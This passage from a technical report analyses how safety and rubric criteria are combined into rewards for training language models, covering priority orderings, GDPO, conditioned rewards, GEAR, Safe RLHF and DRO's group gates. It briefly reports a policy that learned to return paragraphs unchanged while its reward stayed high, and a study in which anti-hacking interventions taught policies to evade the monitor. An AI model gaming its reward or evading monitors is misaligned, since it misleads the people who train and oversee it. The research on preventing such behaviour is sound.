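| Quality | Product, $R \times 0.75$ | Threshold gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.50 (no penalty) |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.35 (penalty of 0.25) |

Under the gate, the better response earns less because the penalty applies once a response crosses the threshold. The gate also subtracts the full 0.25 from a response that only just passes, whereas the product would subtract 0.15, so the gate creates a stronger incentive to shorten such responses.

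These effects may not explain the whole result. The main chat experiments used a very small penalty ($\alpha = 0.00133$), which lowers the score of a response of average length by only about 0.1%. If the threshold runs used the same setting, the jump could reverse the ranking of two responses only if they were almost identical in quality.

A hard gate on safety also makes the reward jump, but crossing the threshold gives the response its helpfulness reward instead of taking some reward away. The length gate can rank a good answer below a mediocre one, but a safety gate can't rank a safe response below an equally helpful unsafe one. The failure of the threshold versions is therefore a reason to be careful about penalties that start once a response is good enough, but only weak evidence against a threshold on safety.

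## Priority orderings, prerequisites and constraints

Under OpenAI's product reward, a very helpful answer can make up for a minor safety violation. A strict priority order rules this out because it compares helpfulness only between equally safe answers. To use this order with GRPO, the designer has to turn it into a score.

### Three levels in one number

Suppose safety comes first, correctness second and style third. Let $a$ and $c$ be pass-or-fail verdicts on safety and correctness, and let $s$ be a style score between 0 and 1. The reward

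$$r = 4a + 2c + s$$

keeps the order, because each weight is larger than all the lower weights combined. The possible rewards form four bands that don't overlap:

| Safe | Correct | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 to 1 |
| No | Yes | 2 to 3 |
| Yes | No | 4 to 5 |
| Yes | Yes | 6 to 7 |

A designer can also choose the bands directly. Scoring every unsafe response 0 and leaving the other two bands unchanged produces a hard gate on safety, much like RLR3's gate on essential criteria.

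The lowest level's score can take any value, but scores on the higher levels must move in steps, and each step must be worth more than all the levels below it combined. If the scores on all three levels move in steps of 0.01, the smallest whole-number weights that achieve this are 10,201, 101 and 1.

Such large weights cause problems when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. The table shows the difference in advantage between two responses that differ only in style, for groups of eight in which half the responses score 0.9 on style and half score 0.5. In the first row, every combination of safety, correctness and style appears once.

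| Group | Weights 4, 2, 1 | Weights 10,201, 101, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Half unsafe, half wrong | 0.18 | 0.00008 |
| All safe, half wrong | 0.39 | 0.008 |
| All safe and correct | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Style has little influence when a higher level varies within the group, and practically none with the large weights. But when all the responses tie on the higher levels, style determines the whole update, however small the style difference is. Scores of 0.51 and 0.49 would also give a gap of 2.00. Once a policy is almost always safe and correct, a lot of its training could therefore consist of fitting small errors in the judge's style scores.

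### Ranking policies instead of responses

The formula applies the priority order strictly to single responses, but training maximizes average reward, so a gain in correctness can outweigh a loss in safety. Suppose one policy is safe 99% of the time and correct 50% of the time, while another is safe 95% of the time and correct 80% of the time. If their style is equal, safety and correctness contribute 3.96 + 1.00 = 4.96 to the first policy's average and 3.80 + 1.60 = 5.40 to the second's. Training would favor the second policy, although it is less safe.

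This conflict arises because the same parameters produce the responses to every prompt, so an update that improves correctness on one prompt can make the policy less safe on another.

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, apply the priority order to policies. Let $J_i(\pi)$ be the expected total of the $i$-th reward under policy $\pi$, and let $\Pi_0$ contain every policy. Each level then keeps only the policies that are close to the best remaining one:

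$$\Pi_i = \Big\{\pi \in \Pi_{i-1} : \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_{i-1}} J_i(\pi') - J_i(\pi) \le \epsilon_i\Big\}.$$

A policy that remains after all the levels is *lexicographically optimal* if every tolerance $\epsilon_i$ is zero. A zero tolerance on safety would leave only the first of the two policies above. With a tolerance of five percentage points, both would remain after the safety level, and the second policy would be chosen for its higher correctness.

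Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, found that standard scalar rewards cannot express most problems with several objectives. Skalse and colleagues therefore use two families of algorithms that keep the rewards separate.

For each reward, the *value-based* algorithms estimate the future total that each action would bring. In a given situation, the agent keeps the actions within a tolerance $\tau$ of the best on the first reward, then narrows these down by the second reward, and so on. The *policy-based* algorithms adjust the policy's parameters directly. They improve the first reward, then improve the second more slowly under a constraint that keeps the first near the level it has reached.

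Skalse and colleagues prove that the value-based algorithms converge to a lexicographically optimal policy. The proof requires that there are finitely many situations and actions, that the agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often, and that $\tau$ is smaller than the smallest gap between the values of two actions, a gap nobody knows in advance.

For any other tolerance $\tau$, they prove that the eventual loss on each of the first two rewards is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the per-step discount factor. With $\tau = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is 1, so a small tolerance at each step can add up to a large loss. The policy-based guarantees depend on the underlying algorithm, and the one for a global optimum assumes two-layer neural networks. None of these results covers a language model trained with GRPO.

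The guarantees also apply only to the final policy, so the agent may behave unsafely while it learns. In one test, an agent drove a car through a busy intersection, with avoiding collisions as its first priority and reaching the destination as its second. None of the algorithms reduced collisions much below the level of random driving, but they still got better at reaching the destination. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully. A hard gate would have given no reward for progress on the second goal until the agent had met the first. That is slower, but arguably better when the car still collides often.

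### Normalizing each reward separately

The standard way to train on several rewards is to add them up and normalize the total, as in the three-level example. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, show what this loses. Suppose there are two rollouts and two pass-or-fail rewards. If the first rollout earns nothing and the second earns one reward, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the second rollout earns both rewards, the advantages are exactly the same. (They divide by the sample standard deviation. The formula used elsewhere in this report would give −1 and +1.)

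Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalizes each reward within the group first and adds the results afterwards. For rollout $j$ and rewards $k = 1, \dots, n$,

$$A_j = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\,\frac{r_{k,j} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}.$$

A final normalization across the whole training batch keeps the advantages from growing as the designer adds rewards. Before this step, a rollout in the example that earns both rewards now gets an advantage of +1.41, twice that of a rollout that earns only one.

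Some differences between rollouts still disappear under GDPO. Suppose three rollouts earn (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives no signal. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here, but the two normalized rewards are exact opposites, so they cancel unless they are weighted unequally.

GDPO did better than GRPO in experiments on tool calling, where a model must produce correctly formatted requests to other software. Averaged over five training runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and produced the correct format in 80.7% of cases, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. A version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation never learned the format.

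Separate normalization has a serious drawback for a strict priority order because it changes the size of each level's differences. Suppose safety, correctness and style have weights 4, 2 and 1, and four responses in a group of eight are safe. Response A is safe but is the only wrong answer, and it scores 0.1 on style. Response B is unsafe but correct, and it scores 0.9 on style. The other six are correct and score 0.5 on style.

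| Response | Safety | Correctness | Style | Summed reward | Weighted sum after separate normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 4.1 | −3.29 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 2.9 | −1.24 |

The summed reward ranks A above B, as the priority order requires, but normalizing each reward separately ranks B above A. A is the only wrong answer out of eight, so it loses more for being wrong than B loses for being one of four unsafe responses. A designer who wants a strict order under GDPO therefore needs larger weights or a different kind of reward.

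### Paying the easier reward only after the harder one

That different kind of reward is a *conditioned reward*, which pays for an easy goal only if the response has reached a harder one. Liu and colleagues write the easy reward as

$$\tilde r_k = r_k \cdot \mathbb{1}[r_l \ge t],$$

where $r_l$ is the harder reward, $t$ is a threshold, and the last factor is 1 when the harder reward reaches the threshold and 0 when it doesn't. They tested it on competition mathematics, where a response earned 1 for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. After conditioning, a short response earned the second point only if its answer was also correct.

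| Response | Both rewards count | Length reward conditioned on correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

When the answer check is pass-or-fail, the last column is a hard gate on the sum. The rule is less strict when the harder reward gives partial credit. In the coding experiments, the main reward was the share of tests passed, and a program earned the length reward only if it passed all of them. A program that passed nine of ten tests still got 0.9, so a group with no perfect program could provide a learning signal.

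An alternative to conditioning is to lower the weight on length. Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches by training DeepSeek-R1-7B at four weights, with and without conditioning. The table shows average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, followed by the share of responses over the length limit. Before this training, the model scored 68.0% and exceeded the limit in 54.2% of its responses.

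| Weight on length | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 68.3%, 0.9% | 68.8%, 0.2% | 68.3%, 10.7% | 70.4%, 4.9% |
| 0.75 | 67.8%, 1.0% | 68.7%, 0.5% | 70.0%, 14.6% | 70.4%, 12.1% |
| 0.5 | 68.7%, 0.9% | 68.6%, 0.5% | 70.4%, 17.1% | 70.8%, 12.3% |
| 0.25 | 68.8%, 2.1% | 69.3%, 1.6% | 70.6%, 20.2% | 71.2%, 13.8% |

Without conditioning, cutting the weight to a quarter raised accuracy by only half a point under either algorithm, and almost every response stayed short. With conditioning, lowering the weight led to longer responses at every step. Conditioning also raised accuracy in most settings. The exception was GRPO at full weight, where it produced more long responses but left accuracy unchanged.

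The weak effect of the weights is surprising because a weight of 0.75 already gives every correct answer a higher reward than every wrong one. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the policy can learn to shorten its answers well before it learns to solve harder problems. In an earlier run with a smaller model, the policy earned almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Under GRPO, normalization probably also weakens the effect of the weights. When every answer in a group is wrong, normalization cancels the weight on length, so the policy learns to shorten its wrong answers as strongly at a weight of 0.25 as at 1. GDPO applies the weight after normalizing within the group, so this cancellation can't explain its results.

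Conditioning removes the length signal from wrong answers. On AIME, the hardest of the five benchmarks, GDPO scored 57.7% with conditioning at full weight, compared with 53.1% without it and 55.4% before training. Conditioning also raised the share of overlong responses from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the 85.6% before training.

It isn't clear that conditioning works better than a lower weight at the same response length. No unconditioned run had more than 2.1% overlong responses on average, while the conditioned runs had 4.9% to 20.2%. Some of the extra accuracy may come from allowing longer responses, and a weight of 0.1 or 0.05 might have had the same effect. Liu and colleagues didn't test weights below 0.25, and they don't report repeated training runs for this comparison.

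### Withholding credit when a prerequisite fails

A conditioned reward links two goals. In a long rubric, many criteria may depend on others, and each failure should cancel only the credit that relied on it. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* represents these links as a graph for each rubric. Its method, GEAR (Graphical Event Aggregation for Rubric rewards), has a language model read the prompt and the rubric before training and draw three kinds of link from a parent criterion to a child:

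- **Weak prerequisite:** if the parent fails, the child keeps 60% of its credit.
- **Strong prerequisite:** the child keeps 20%.
- **Activation:** the child counts for nothing unless the parent holds.

The judge gives each criterion $i$ a score $p_i$ between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to hold. GEAR works through the graph from parents to children and computes an adjusted score

$$q_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \text{parents}(i)} \big(q_j + (1-q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big),$$

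where $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that the child keeps when parent $j$ fails. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

The graph-building instructions contain example criteria about a patient with leg cramps. The table combines four of them into a small graph, with invented weights and scores. The response being scored concludes that low potassium isn't the cause but doesn't explain that the patient's potassium level is normal.

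| Criterion | Prerequisite | Weight | Judge's score | With hard gating | With GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Explains that a potassium level of 3.9 is normal | None | 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2. Concludes that low potassium is unlikely to be the main cause | 1, strong | 3 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3. Suggests a muscle strain from frequent soccer | None | 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4. Adds that warm compresses may help | 3, weak | 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
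| **Reward** | | | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

For criterion 2, the calculation is 0.90 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.2) = 0.25. Under hard gating, a child criterion gets no credit if its parent scores below 0.5. Unlike the vetoes in earlier sections, this gate does not affect the score for the unrelated advice about muscle strain.

The soft rule is also less sensitive to a judge's uncertainty. If the score for criterion 1 rose from 0.45 to 0.55, hard gating would raise the score for criterion 2 from 0 to 0.90, while GEAR would raise it from 0.50 to 0.58.

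An activation link that controls a penalty can wrongly turn it off. In one printed example, the parent is "Mentions the patient is pregnant" and the child is a penalty for recommending a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy. If the judge applies the parent to the response, an answer that recommends the drug and never mentions the pregnancy receives no penalty. A designer could avoid this by making the penalty depend on whether the patient in the prompt is pregnant.

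The experiments used GRPO to train two models on medical, writing and legal tasks. The table gives the average score across these tasks, for three training runs of each kind.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gating along the graph | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Sum, with prerequisites written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

GEAR's lead of 6 to 7 points is many times the variation between runs, which was 0.7 points or less on these averages. GEAR kept a similar lead even under HealthBench's official scoring, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, which is the kind of measure that the weighted sum rewards. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of responses, people preferred GEAR's response in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties.

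Over half of the gain doesn't require a graph calculation. Writing conditions such as "only if the response has explained that the level is normal" into the criteria and adding up the scores as usual raised the average by 3.7 points, compared with 6.8 for GEAR. The links do have to be correct. With randomly rewired links, the Qwen model scored 65.6, slightly below the plain sum.

Hard gating did worse than no gate at all, but the baseline may have been much stricter than its description suggests, which could explain the result. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* measured how much of a child's credit each rule keeps when the judge accepts both parent and child. Hard gating kept only 19% and GEAR 27%. When the parent passes, a gate should reduce the child's credit only if another parent or the parent's own prerequisite has failed, and 70% of the dependent criteria have only one parent.

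Unearned credit reportedly fell by 96.5%, from 0.0922 to 0.0032, but a single failed strong prerequisite removes at most 80% of a child's credit. A reduction that large would require most of the unearned credit to depend on activation links or on several failed parents, and the reported statistics don't break the links down by type. In a smaller test with 300 cases labeled by people, the reduction was 88%, and GEAR kept 65% of legitimate credit compared with 23% for hard gating.

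The method can't express every dependency. For example, it has no link for "either of these two explanations is enough". A wrong link also withholds credit from good responses. Two annotators accepted 91.7% of the 180 links they checked, but nobody measured how many links were missing from the graphs.

### A limit on average harm

Gates, priority orders and prerequisite graphs act on the score of a response, while a constraint limits how the policy behaves overall. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, brought this approach to training language models on human preferences. Crowdworkers compared pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmfulness, so they didn't have to weigh one quality against the other. From these comparisons, Dai and colleagues trained a reward model $R$ for helpfulness and a cost model $C$ for harm, with positive costs for harmful responses and negative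 costs for harmless ones.

Their first formulation requires $C \le 0$ for every response the policy could give. They considered this too hard to guarantee through reinforcement learning and replaced it with a limit on the average:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0,$$

where a larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. Training maximizes $R - \lambda C$ and adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ as it goes. While the average cost is above the limit, $\lambda$ rises and harm costs more. Once the policy meets the limit, $\lambda$ falls and helpfulness matters more. The designer therefore sets a limit on harm and doesn't have to guess a fixed weight.

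In an average, harmless responses can offset harmful ones. The table shows invented costs for three policies, with 100 responses each and a limit of $d = 0$.

| Policy | Costs | Average cost | Harmful responses | Meets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 at −1, 5 at +10 | −0.45 | 5% | Yes |
| 2 | 60 at −1, 40 at +1 | −0.20 | 40% | Yes |
| 3 | 99 at −0.1, 1 at +10 | +0.001 | 1% | No |

Policy 3 is the only one that exceeds the limit, even though it has the fewest harmful responses. Setting $d = 0.5$ would exclude all three policies, but Policy 1 could qualify again by lowering the cost of its harmless responses from −1 to −1.1, without changing the five harmful ones. Its harmless responses would then compensate for its harmful ones, much as a high score on one criterion can compensate for a low score on another.

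A cost of 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one would avoid this problem. The average cost would then be the violation rate, which the designer could limit to 1%, for example. But all violations would count the same.

A constraint can also lead to a different policy than a priority order. Suppose one policy causes harm in 1% of its responses, and a slightly less helpful one does so in 0.2%. The first is better under a 1% limit on harm, but the second is better under a priority order that puts safety first. Skalse and colleagues recommend the priority order when a designer wants a policy to be as safe as possible but doesn't know how safe it can be.

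### Testing the limit on held-out prompts

Dai and colleagues steer the policy towards the limit without guaranteeing that the finished model meets it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a final test:

1. They split the prompts into one set for training and one for testing.
2. They train the policy under a stricter version of the limit, which adds a margin for uncertainty to the average cost. This makes the policy more likely to pass the test.
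3. They measure the finished policy's costs on the test prompts and calculate an upper confidence bound on its true average cost.
4. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the original model.

For $m$ test responses with mean cost $\bar C$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the bound is

$$U = \bar C + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1},$$

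where $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of approving a policy that breaks the limit. The formula assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution, which is a reasonable approximation for large samples.

The guarantee still applies only to the average cost. Suppose Policy 1 answers 1,000 test prompts, and 50 of its answers have a cost of +10. The mean is −0.45 and the standard deviation is about 2.4, so the 95% upper confidence bound is −0.45 + 0.12 = −0.33. The policy passes a test with a limit of zero, although one answer in twenty is severely harmful. The test also assumes the cost model's scores are correct, and its result applies only to prompts like those in the test set.

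### Why a veto doesn't set a violation rate

Under a per-response veto, training maximizes the pass rate times the mean score of the passing responses. Suppose one policy always passes and scores 0.5 on average, while another passes 80% of the time and averages 0.7 when it passes. Their mean rewards are 0.50 and 0.56, so training favors the second policy even though 20% of its responses violate the veto criterion.

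In this example, giving harmful responses a reward below −0.3 instead of 0 would reverse the preference. The right value depends on how much quality the policy would gain by taking more risks, and this gain changes during training. The multiplier in *Safe RLHF* adjusts the penalty for harm automatically, increasing it for as long as the policy exceeds the limit.

A veto also has less effect as violations become rare. If 1% of rollouts are harmful, only 8% of groups of eight rollouts contain a harmful one, and in the rest the veto changes nothing. At a rate of 0.1%, fewer than 1% of groups contain one. The policy then gets very little training against its remaining violations, while the rest of the reward keeps changing its behavior.

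A developer who needs to keep violations below a particular rate can still train with a veto and test the finished policy separately. Counting violations works better for this test than averaging costs. If 1,000 independent test responses contain no violations, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.3%, provided that the judge doesn't miss any violations and that users' prompts are similar to the test prompts.

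## Gates that discard groups of responses before training on them

In the designs so far, a failed criterion lowers the reward of the response that failed it. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (DRO; Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, Microsoft and UCLA, June 2025) keeps the rubric out of the reward. It ranks responses with a separate score and uses the rubric only to decide whether to train on a group of rollouts or discard it. Xu and colleagues call this constrained training, but unlike the constraints in the previous section, it does not limit the policy's average harm or failure rate.

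### A reward that ignores the answer

DRO is for tasks that have a good reference answer but no program to check a response against it, such as revising a paragraph of a scientific paper after peer review. The policy reasons first and then writes its answer. The score that ranks the rollouts, the *Reasoning Reflection Reward* (R3), measures how likely the reference answer becomes after that reasoning:

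1. The policy writes 16 rollouts for a prompt.
2. The code replaces each rollout's answer with the reference answer and reads off the probability that the model gives to each token of the reference.
3. It averages these probabilities, with more weight on tokens whose probability changes from rollout to rollout.

Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability of reference token $j$ after the reasoning in rollout $i$, and $\sigma_j$ its standard deviation across the group. Then

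$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{e^{\omega\sigma_j}}{\sum_k e^{\omega\sigma_k}}\,\text{clip}(p_{ij}, \lambda_{\text{low}}, \lambda_{\text{high}}).$$

The clipping limits are about 0.05 and 0.85, and $\omega$ is between 1 and 2. The standard deviation of a probability can't go much above 0.5, so the most variable token gets less than three times the weight of a token that doesn't vary.

Xu and colleagues weight the tokens because typically only 2% to 3% of a reference answer depends on the reasoning. In one of their examples, the model works out in the first rollout that a section of the paper has moved and adjusts the paragraph, but in the second it gives up. R3 ranked the two rollouts correctly, while a plain average scored the second higher because the better reasoning made a single token, the digit "2", less likely.

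The policy's own answer never enters this score, so R3 alone can't tell whether the answer is any good.

### The model that stopped revising

Training with R3 alone on ParaRev, a dataset of paragraph revisions, sometimes taught the policy to return the paragraph unchanged while its reward stayed high. In the run that Xu and colleagues show, the policy explored briefly before its entropy (the randomness of its output) fell to near zero. After that, it rarely sampled revisions that could have earned a higher reward.

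Their explanation is that when the policy doesn't find useful edits, leaving the text alone maximizes the score. This makes sense if the reference revision shares much of its wording with the original, because reasoning that ends in "change nothing" would still make most of the reference likely. GRPO's normalization adds to the problem by turning small differences in R3 between 16 equally useless responses into full-sized advantages.

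### Two conditions for keeping a group

To stop this, DRO checks the final answers. Before training on a prompt, the reference policy (a copy of the model that the training uses for comparison) reads the prompt and the reference answer and writes up to ten yes-or-no items that any correct answer must satisfy. The code verifies that the reference answer passes them all. The same model then judges the rollouts, with instructions to answer "No" when uncertain. A group has to pass two gates:

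- **Coverage gate:** at least $\mu$ rollouts satisfy each item.
- **Consistency gate:** each rollout in the top $\rho$% by R3 satisfies at least $\nu$% of the items.

Xu and colleagues set $\mu = 1$, $\rho = 25$ and $\nu = 60$. With 16 rollouts and ten items, each item needs at least one rollout that satisfies it, and the four highest-scoring rollouts must each satisfy at least six items. If the group fails either condition, the code discards all 16 rollouts but leaves the prompt in the training set.

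The coverage gate rejects a group if at least one item requires a change but no rollout revised anything. The consistency gate is for groups where some rollouts did the task but R3 gives higher scores to others that didn't. This gate checks the highest-scoring rollouts because training increases their probability the most.

Neither gate requires a given response to satisfy any particular item. A top-scoring rollout can miss four of the ten items, including the most important one, as long as another rollout satisfies that one. Satisfying some items can therefore still make up for missing others within the consistency gate. The 12 lower-scoring rollouts can fail almost every item.

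The coverage gate can also be too strict. If no rollout in a group satisfies a particular item, the gate discards the whole group, so the policy can't learn from it about the other nine items.

*SetGRPO* (2026) also accepts or rejects whole groups, but it bases the decision on uncertainty in the judge's scores rather than on failed items. It estimates the range of updates that the uncertain scores allow and rejects the group if the worst update in that range would point in the wrong direction.

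### The same group under four rules

Rejecting a group and zeroing a reward have different effects in mixed groups. For example, with four rollouts, a five-item rubric and $\rho = 25$, the consistency gate checks only the top rollout, A, which must satisfy three items. Rollout B satisfies all five, so the group passes the coverage gate.

The table shows the advantages under R3 alone, under DRO's gates, and under a hard gate that gives zero to any response with fewer than three items. The last column follows *Sample More to Think Less* (Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues, 2025), which keeps a fixed number of responses from each group (here the two with the most items) and sets the advantages of the others to zero.

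| Rollout | R3 | Items satisfied | R3 alone | DRO | Failures zeroed | Only the best two kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 2 | +1.34 | Discarded | −0.99 | 0 |
| B | 0.50 | 5 | +0.45 | Discarded | +1.21 | +1.00 |
| C | 0.40 | 4 | −0.45 | Discarded | +0.77 | −1.00 |
| D | 0.30 | 1 | −1.34 | Discarded | −0.99 | 0 |

R3 alone would reinforce A, which fails three of the five items. DRO prevents that, but the policy also learns nothing from B, the only response that passes all five items. With the same verdicts, the hard gate makes A and D less likely and B and C more likely.

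Keeping only the best two saves B without penalizing A or D. But because this rule computes the mean and standard deviation from the kept responses, C gets −1.00 just for having a lower R3 score than B. Shrivastava and colleagues used the rule to shorten answers by sampling up to 24 responses and training on eight or fewer. It removed 46% to 71% of the growth in length that GRPO caused, without losing accuracy, but it required extra sampling.

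If the R3 scores of A and B were swapped, the top rollout would satisfy every item, so DRO would accept the group and train on R3 as usual. A satisfies two items and would get +0.45, while C satisfies four and would get −0.45. Training would make A more likely, even though it fails most of the rubric, because a better response scored above it. The hard gate would give A −0.96 and C +0.58.

If every response in a group fails, rejection and zeroing have the same effect, because a group whose rewards are all equal gives no training signal. Both would stop the policy from reinforcing groups in which all 16 responses left the paragraph unchanged. Neither could get a policy to revise again once it had stopped revising on every prompt. But while a few rollouts still make good revisions, zeroing the others would push the policy back towards revising, and rejection wouldn't.

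DRO can still raise the pass rate indirectly. A high-scoring response that fails the rubric tends to get its group discarded, so it rarely receives its large positive advantage, while one that passes usually does. Using the rubric only to discard groups also keeps the judge's verdicts from ranking one response against another. Xu and colleagues distrust such rankings because scores on separate criteria are noisy and language models assign weights unreliably.

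Training a model away from failed responses also has a drawback. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested several ways to use a monitor that flags reward hacking, including penalizing responses and dropping them. Interventions that gave the policy more learning signal could suppress the hacking, but they were also more likely to teach it to evade the monitor. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), whose agents aren't language models, reports that discarding harmful experience worked better than giving it a large negative reward.

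### With the gates, without them, and with the rubric in the reward

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on three datasets with long answers:

- **ParaRev** asks for a revised paragraph, given the surrounding paper and the reviewers' comments.
- **RaR-Medicine** contains the medical questions from *Rubrics as Rewards*.
- **ContractNLI** asks whether a contract supports, contradicts or doesn't mention each of 17 statements.

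For the first two, OpenAI's o4-mini compared each trained model's answers with the untrained model's, in both orders, so a score of 50 means no improvement. The ContractNLI score is macro-F1, which averages an accuracy-like score across the three labels. Some runs also used a *variance filter*, which removes prompts where even the most variable reference tokens hardly change between rollouts.

| Training | ParaRev | RaR-Medicine | ContractNLI |
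|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 50.0 | 68.1 |
| Rubric reward only | 55.9 | 53.4 | 75.4 |
| R3 only | 57.8 | 54.2 | 80.6 |
| R3 plus rubric reward | 54.6 | 52.1 | Not reported |
| R3 with variance filter | 59.8 | 55.7 | Not reported |
| R3 with gates | 61.6 | 56.1 | 80.8 |
| R3 with gates and variance filter | 63.7 | 57.6 | 84.5 |

The gates added 3.8 points on ParaRev without the filter and 3.9 with it, and 1.9 points on RaR-Medicine either way. This consistency is reassuring because the scores have no error bars. ParaRev has about 2,400 test paragraphs, so each win rate has a sampling error of roughly one point. The choice of test paragraphs therefore probably doesn't explain the gain on ParaRev, but differences between training runs might.

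The gain on ParaRev probably doesn't come from comparing a working policy with a collapsed one, because a model that returned every paragraph unchanged would be unlikely to beat the untrained model 57.8% of the time. Xu and colleagues selected the checkpoint with the best validation reward from each run, so the R3-only score may come from before the collapse.

The gates made almost no difference on ContractNLI. Its answers are structured data, and Xu and colleagues say the important properties of those answers are hard to express as yes-or-no items.

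Adding the rubric score to R3 with equal weight did worse than using either score alone. On ParaRev, the policy again stopped revising. GRPO's normalization can explain why the rubric didn't prevent this. If all 16 responses leave the paragraph unchanged, the rubric gives them nearly the same score, so the update is about the same as with R3 alone. This doesn't explain the drop on RaR-Medicine, where the paper mentions no such collapse.

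The two methods in this comparison use different verdicts, although the paper describes them as identical. For the reward, GPT-5 wrote graded criteria, the training code added new ones as the policy changed, and GPT-4o scored each from 0 to 2. For the gates, the model's reference copy wrote and judged yes-or-no items. The comparison also uses the gated run with the variance filter. Without the filter, the gates' lead over the summed reward falls from 9.1 to 7.0 points on ParaRev and from 5.5 to 4.0 on RaR-Medicine.

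Strikingly, the gates outperformed a summed reward even with a much weaker judge. But Xu and colleagues didn't test a hard gate that multiplies R3 by zero when a response fails, so the results don't show that discarding a whole group works better than zeroing R3 for only the responses that failed.

DRO also depends on its reference answers, which are used for both R3 and the rubric. When Xu and colleagues replaced the human references with the best of four answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the ParaRev score fell from 63.7 to 57.4 and the RaR-Medicine score from 57.6 to 55.1.

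### What discarding costs

The gates reject a group only after the policy has generated its 16 responses and the judge has read them. The trained model averages 1,900 tokens per response on ParaRev, so each rejection wastes about 30,000 generated tokens.

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) measured a similar overhead in mathematics, where it discarded only zero-variance groups. Training used 62.4% of the generated samples, and sampling replacement groups raised the compute used for generation to 1.8 times the original. The discarded groups gave the policy nothing to learn from, whereas a group that DRO rejects usually has differences in R3 that could have taught the policy something, whether helpful or harmful.

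The full method processed 4% to 14% fewer samples per hour than training on a plain average of the token probabilities, but it reached similar performance on ParaRev in 370 GPU-hours, compared with 1,008. Xu and colleagues credit most of the saving to the variance filter, which keeps 18% of the ParaRev prompts, so the difference in GPU-hours is weak evidence of how much compute the gates themselves use.

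Rejections became less frequent during training on ParaRev and RaR-Medicine. On ContractNLI they continued at a fairly steady rate, which fits the gates' small effect there. The plot gives the cumulative share of each run's total rejections, so it shows when rejections happened but not what fraction of groups the gates discarded.

The share of rubric items the policy satisfied on test prompts also rose, from 46.2% to 81.4% on ParaRev, from 51.7% to 77.6% on RaR-Medicine, and from 76.3% to 87.2% on ContractNLI. These figures compare the untrained model with full DRO, so R3 and the variance filter may account for part of the increase.

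A rise of this size would make the consistency gate discard far fewer groups. Suppose a rubric has ten independent items. At a pass rate of 46.2% per item, 29% of responses would satisfy at least six, and all four top-scoring rollouts would do so in fewer than 1% of groups. At 81.4%, all four would do so in 91% of groups. Real items tend to pass or fail together, which makes the change less extreme, but a threshold that suits a trained policy can still discard most of an untrained policy's groups. A designer could start with a lower $\nu$ and raise it as the policy improves.

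## How gated items are chosen, and what a wrong verdict costs

In DRO, a copy of the model decides which items every correct answer must satisfy. Other designs use labels from a rubric-writing model, expert judgment, domain rules, or failures seen in training. Choosing gated items matters more than choosing ordinary criteria, because one wrong verdict on a gated item can cancel the whole reward for a good response.

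### Labels from the rubric-writing model

The cheapest method is to have the model that writes the rubric label each item. Gunjal and colleagues use four labels:

| Label | Meaning | Weight in training | Share of medical items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | Critical facts or safety checks | 1.0 | 30.7% |
| Important | Key reasoning or completeness | 0.7 | 34.1% |
| Optional | Style or extra depth | 0.3 | 22.1% |
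| Pitfall | Common mistakes or omissions | 0.9 | 13.1% |

For Essential items, their instructions for science rubrics add that "omission invalidates the response". The weighted sum doesn't enforce this, as the bicarbonate rubric showed. An average medical rubric has 2.4 Essential items, which carry about 42% of the total weight, so a response that misses all of them but meets everything else still scores about 0.58.

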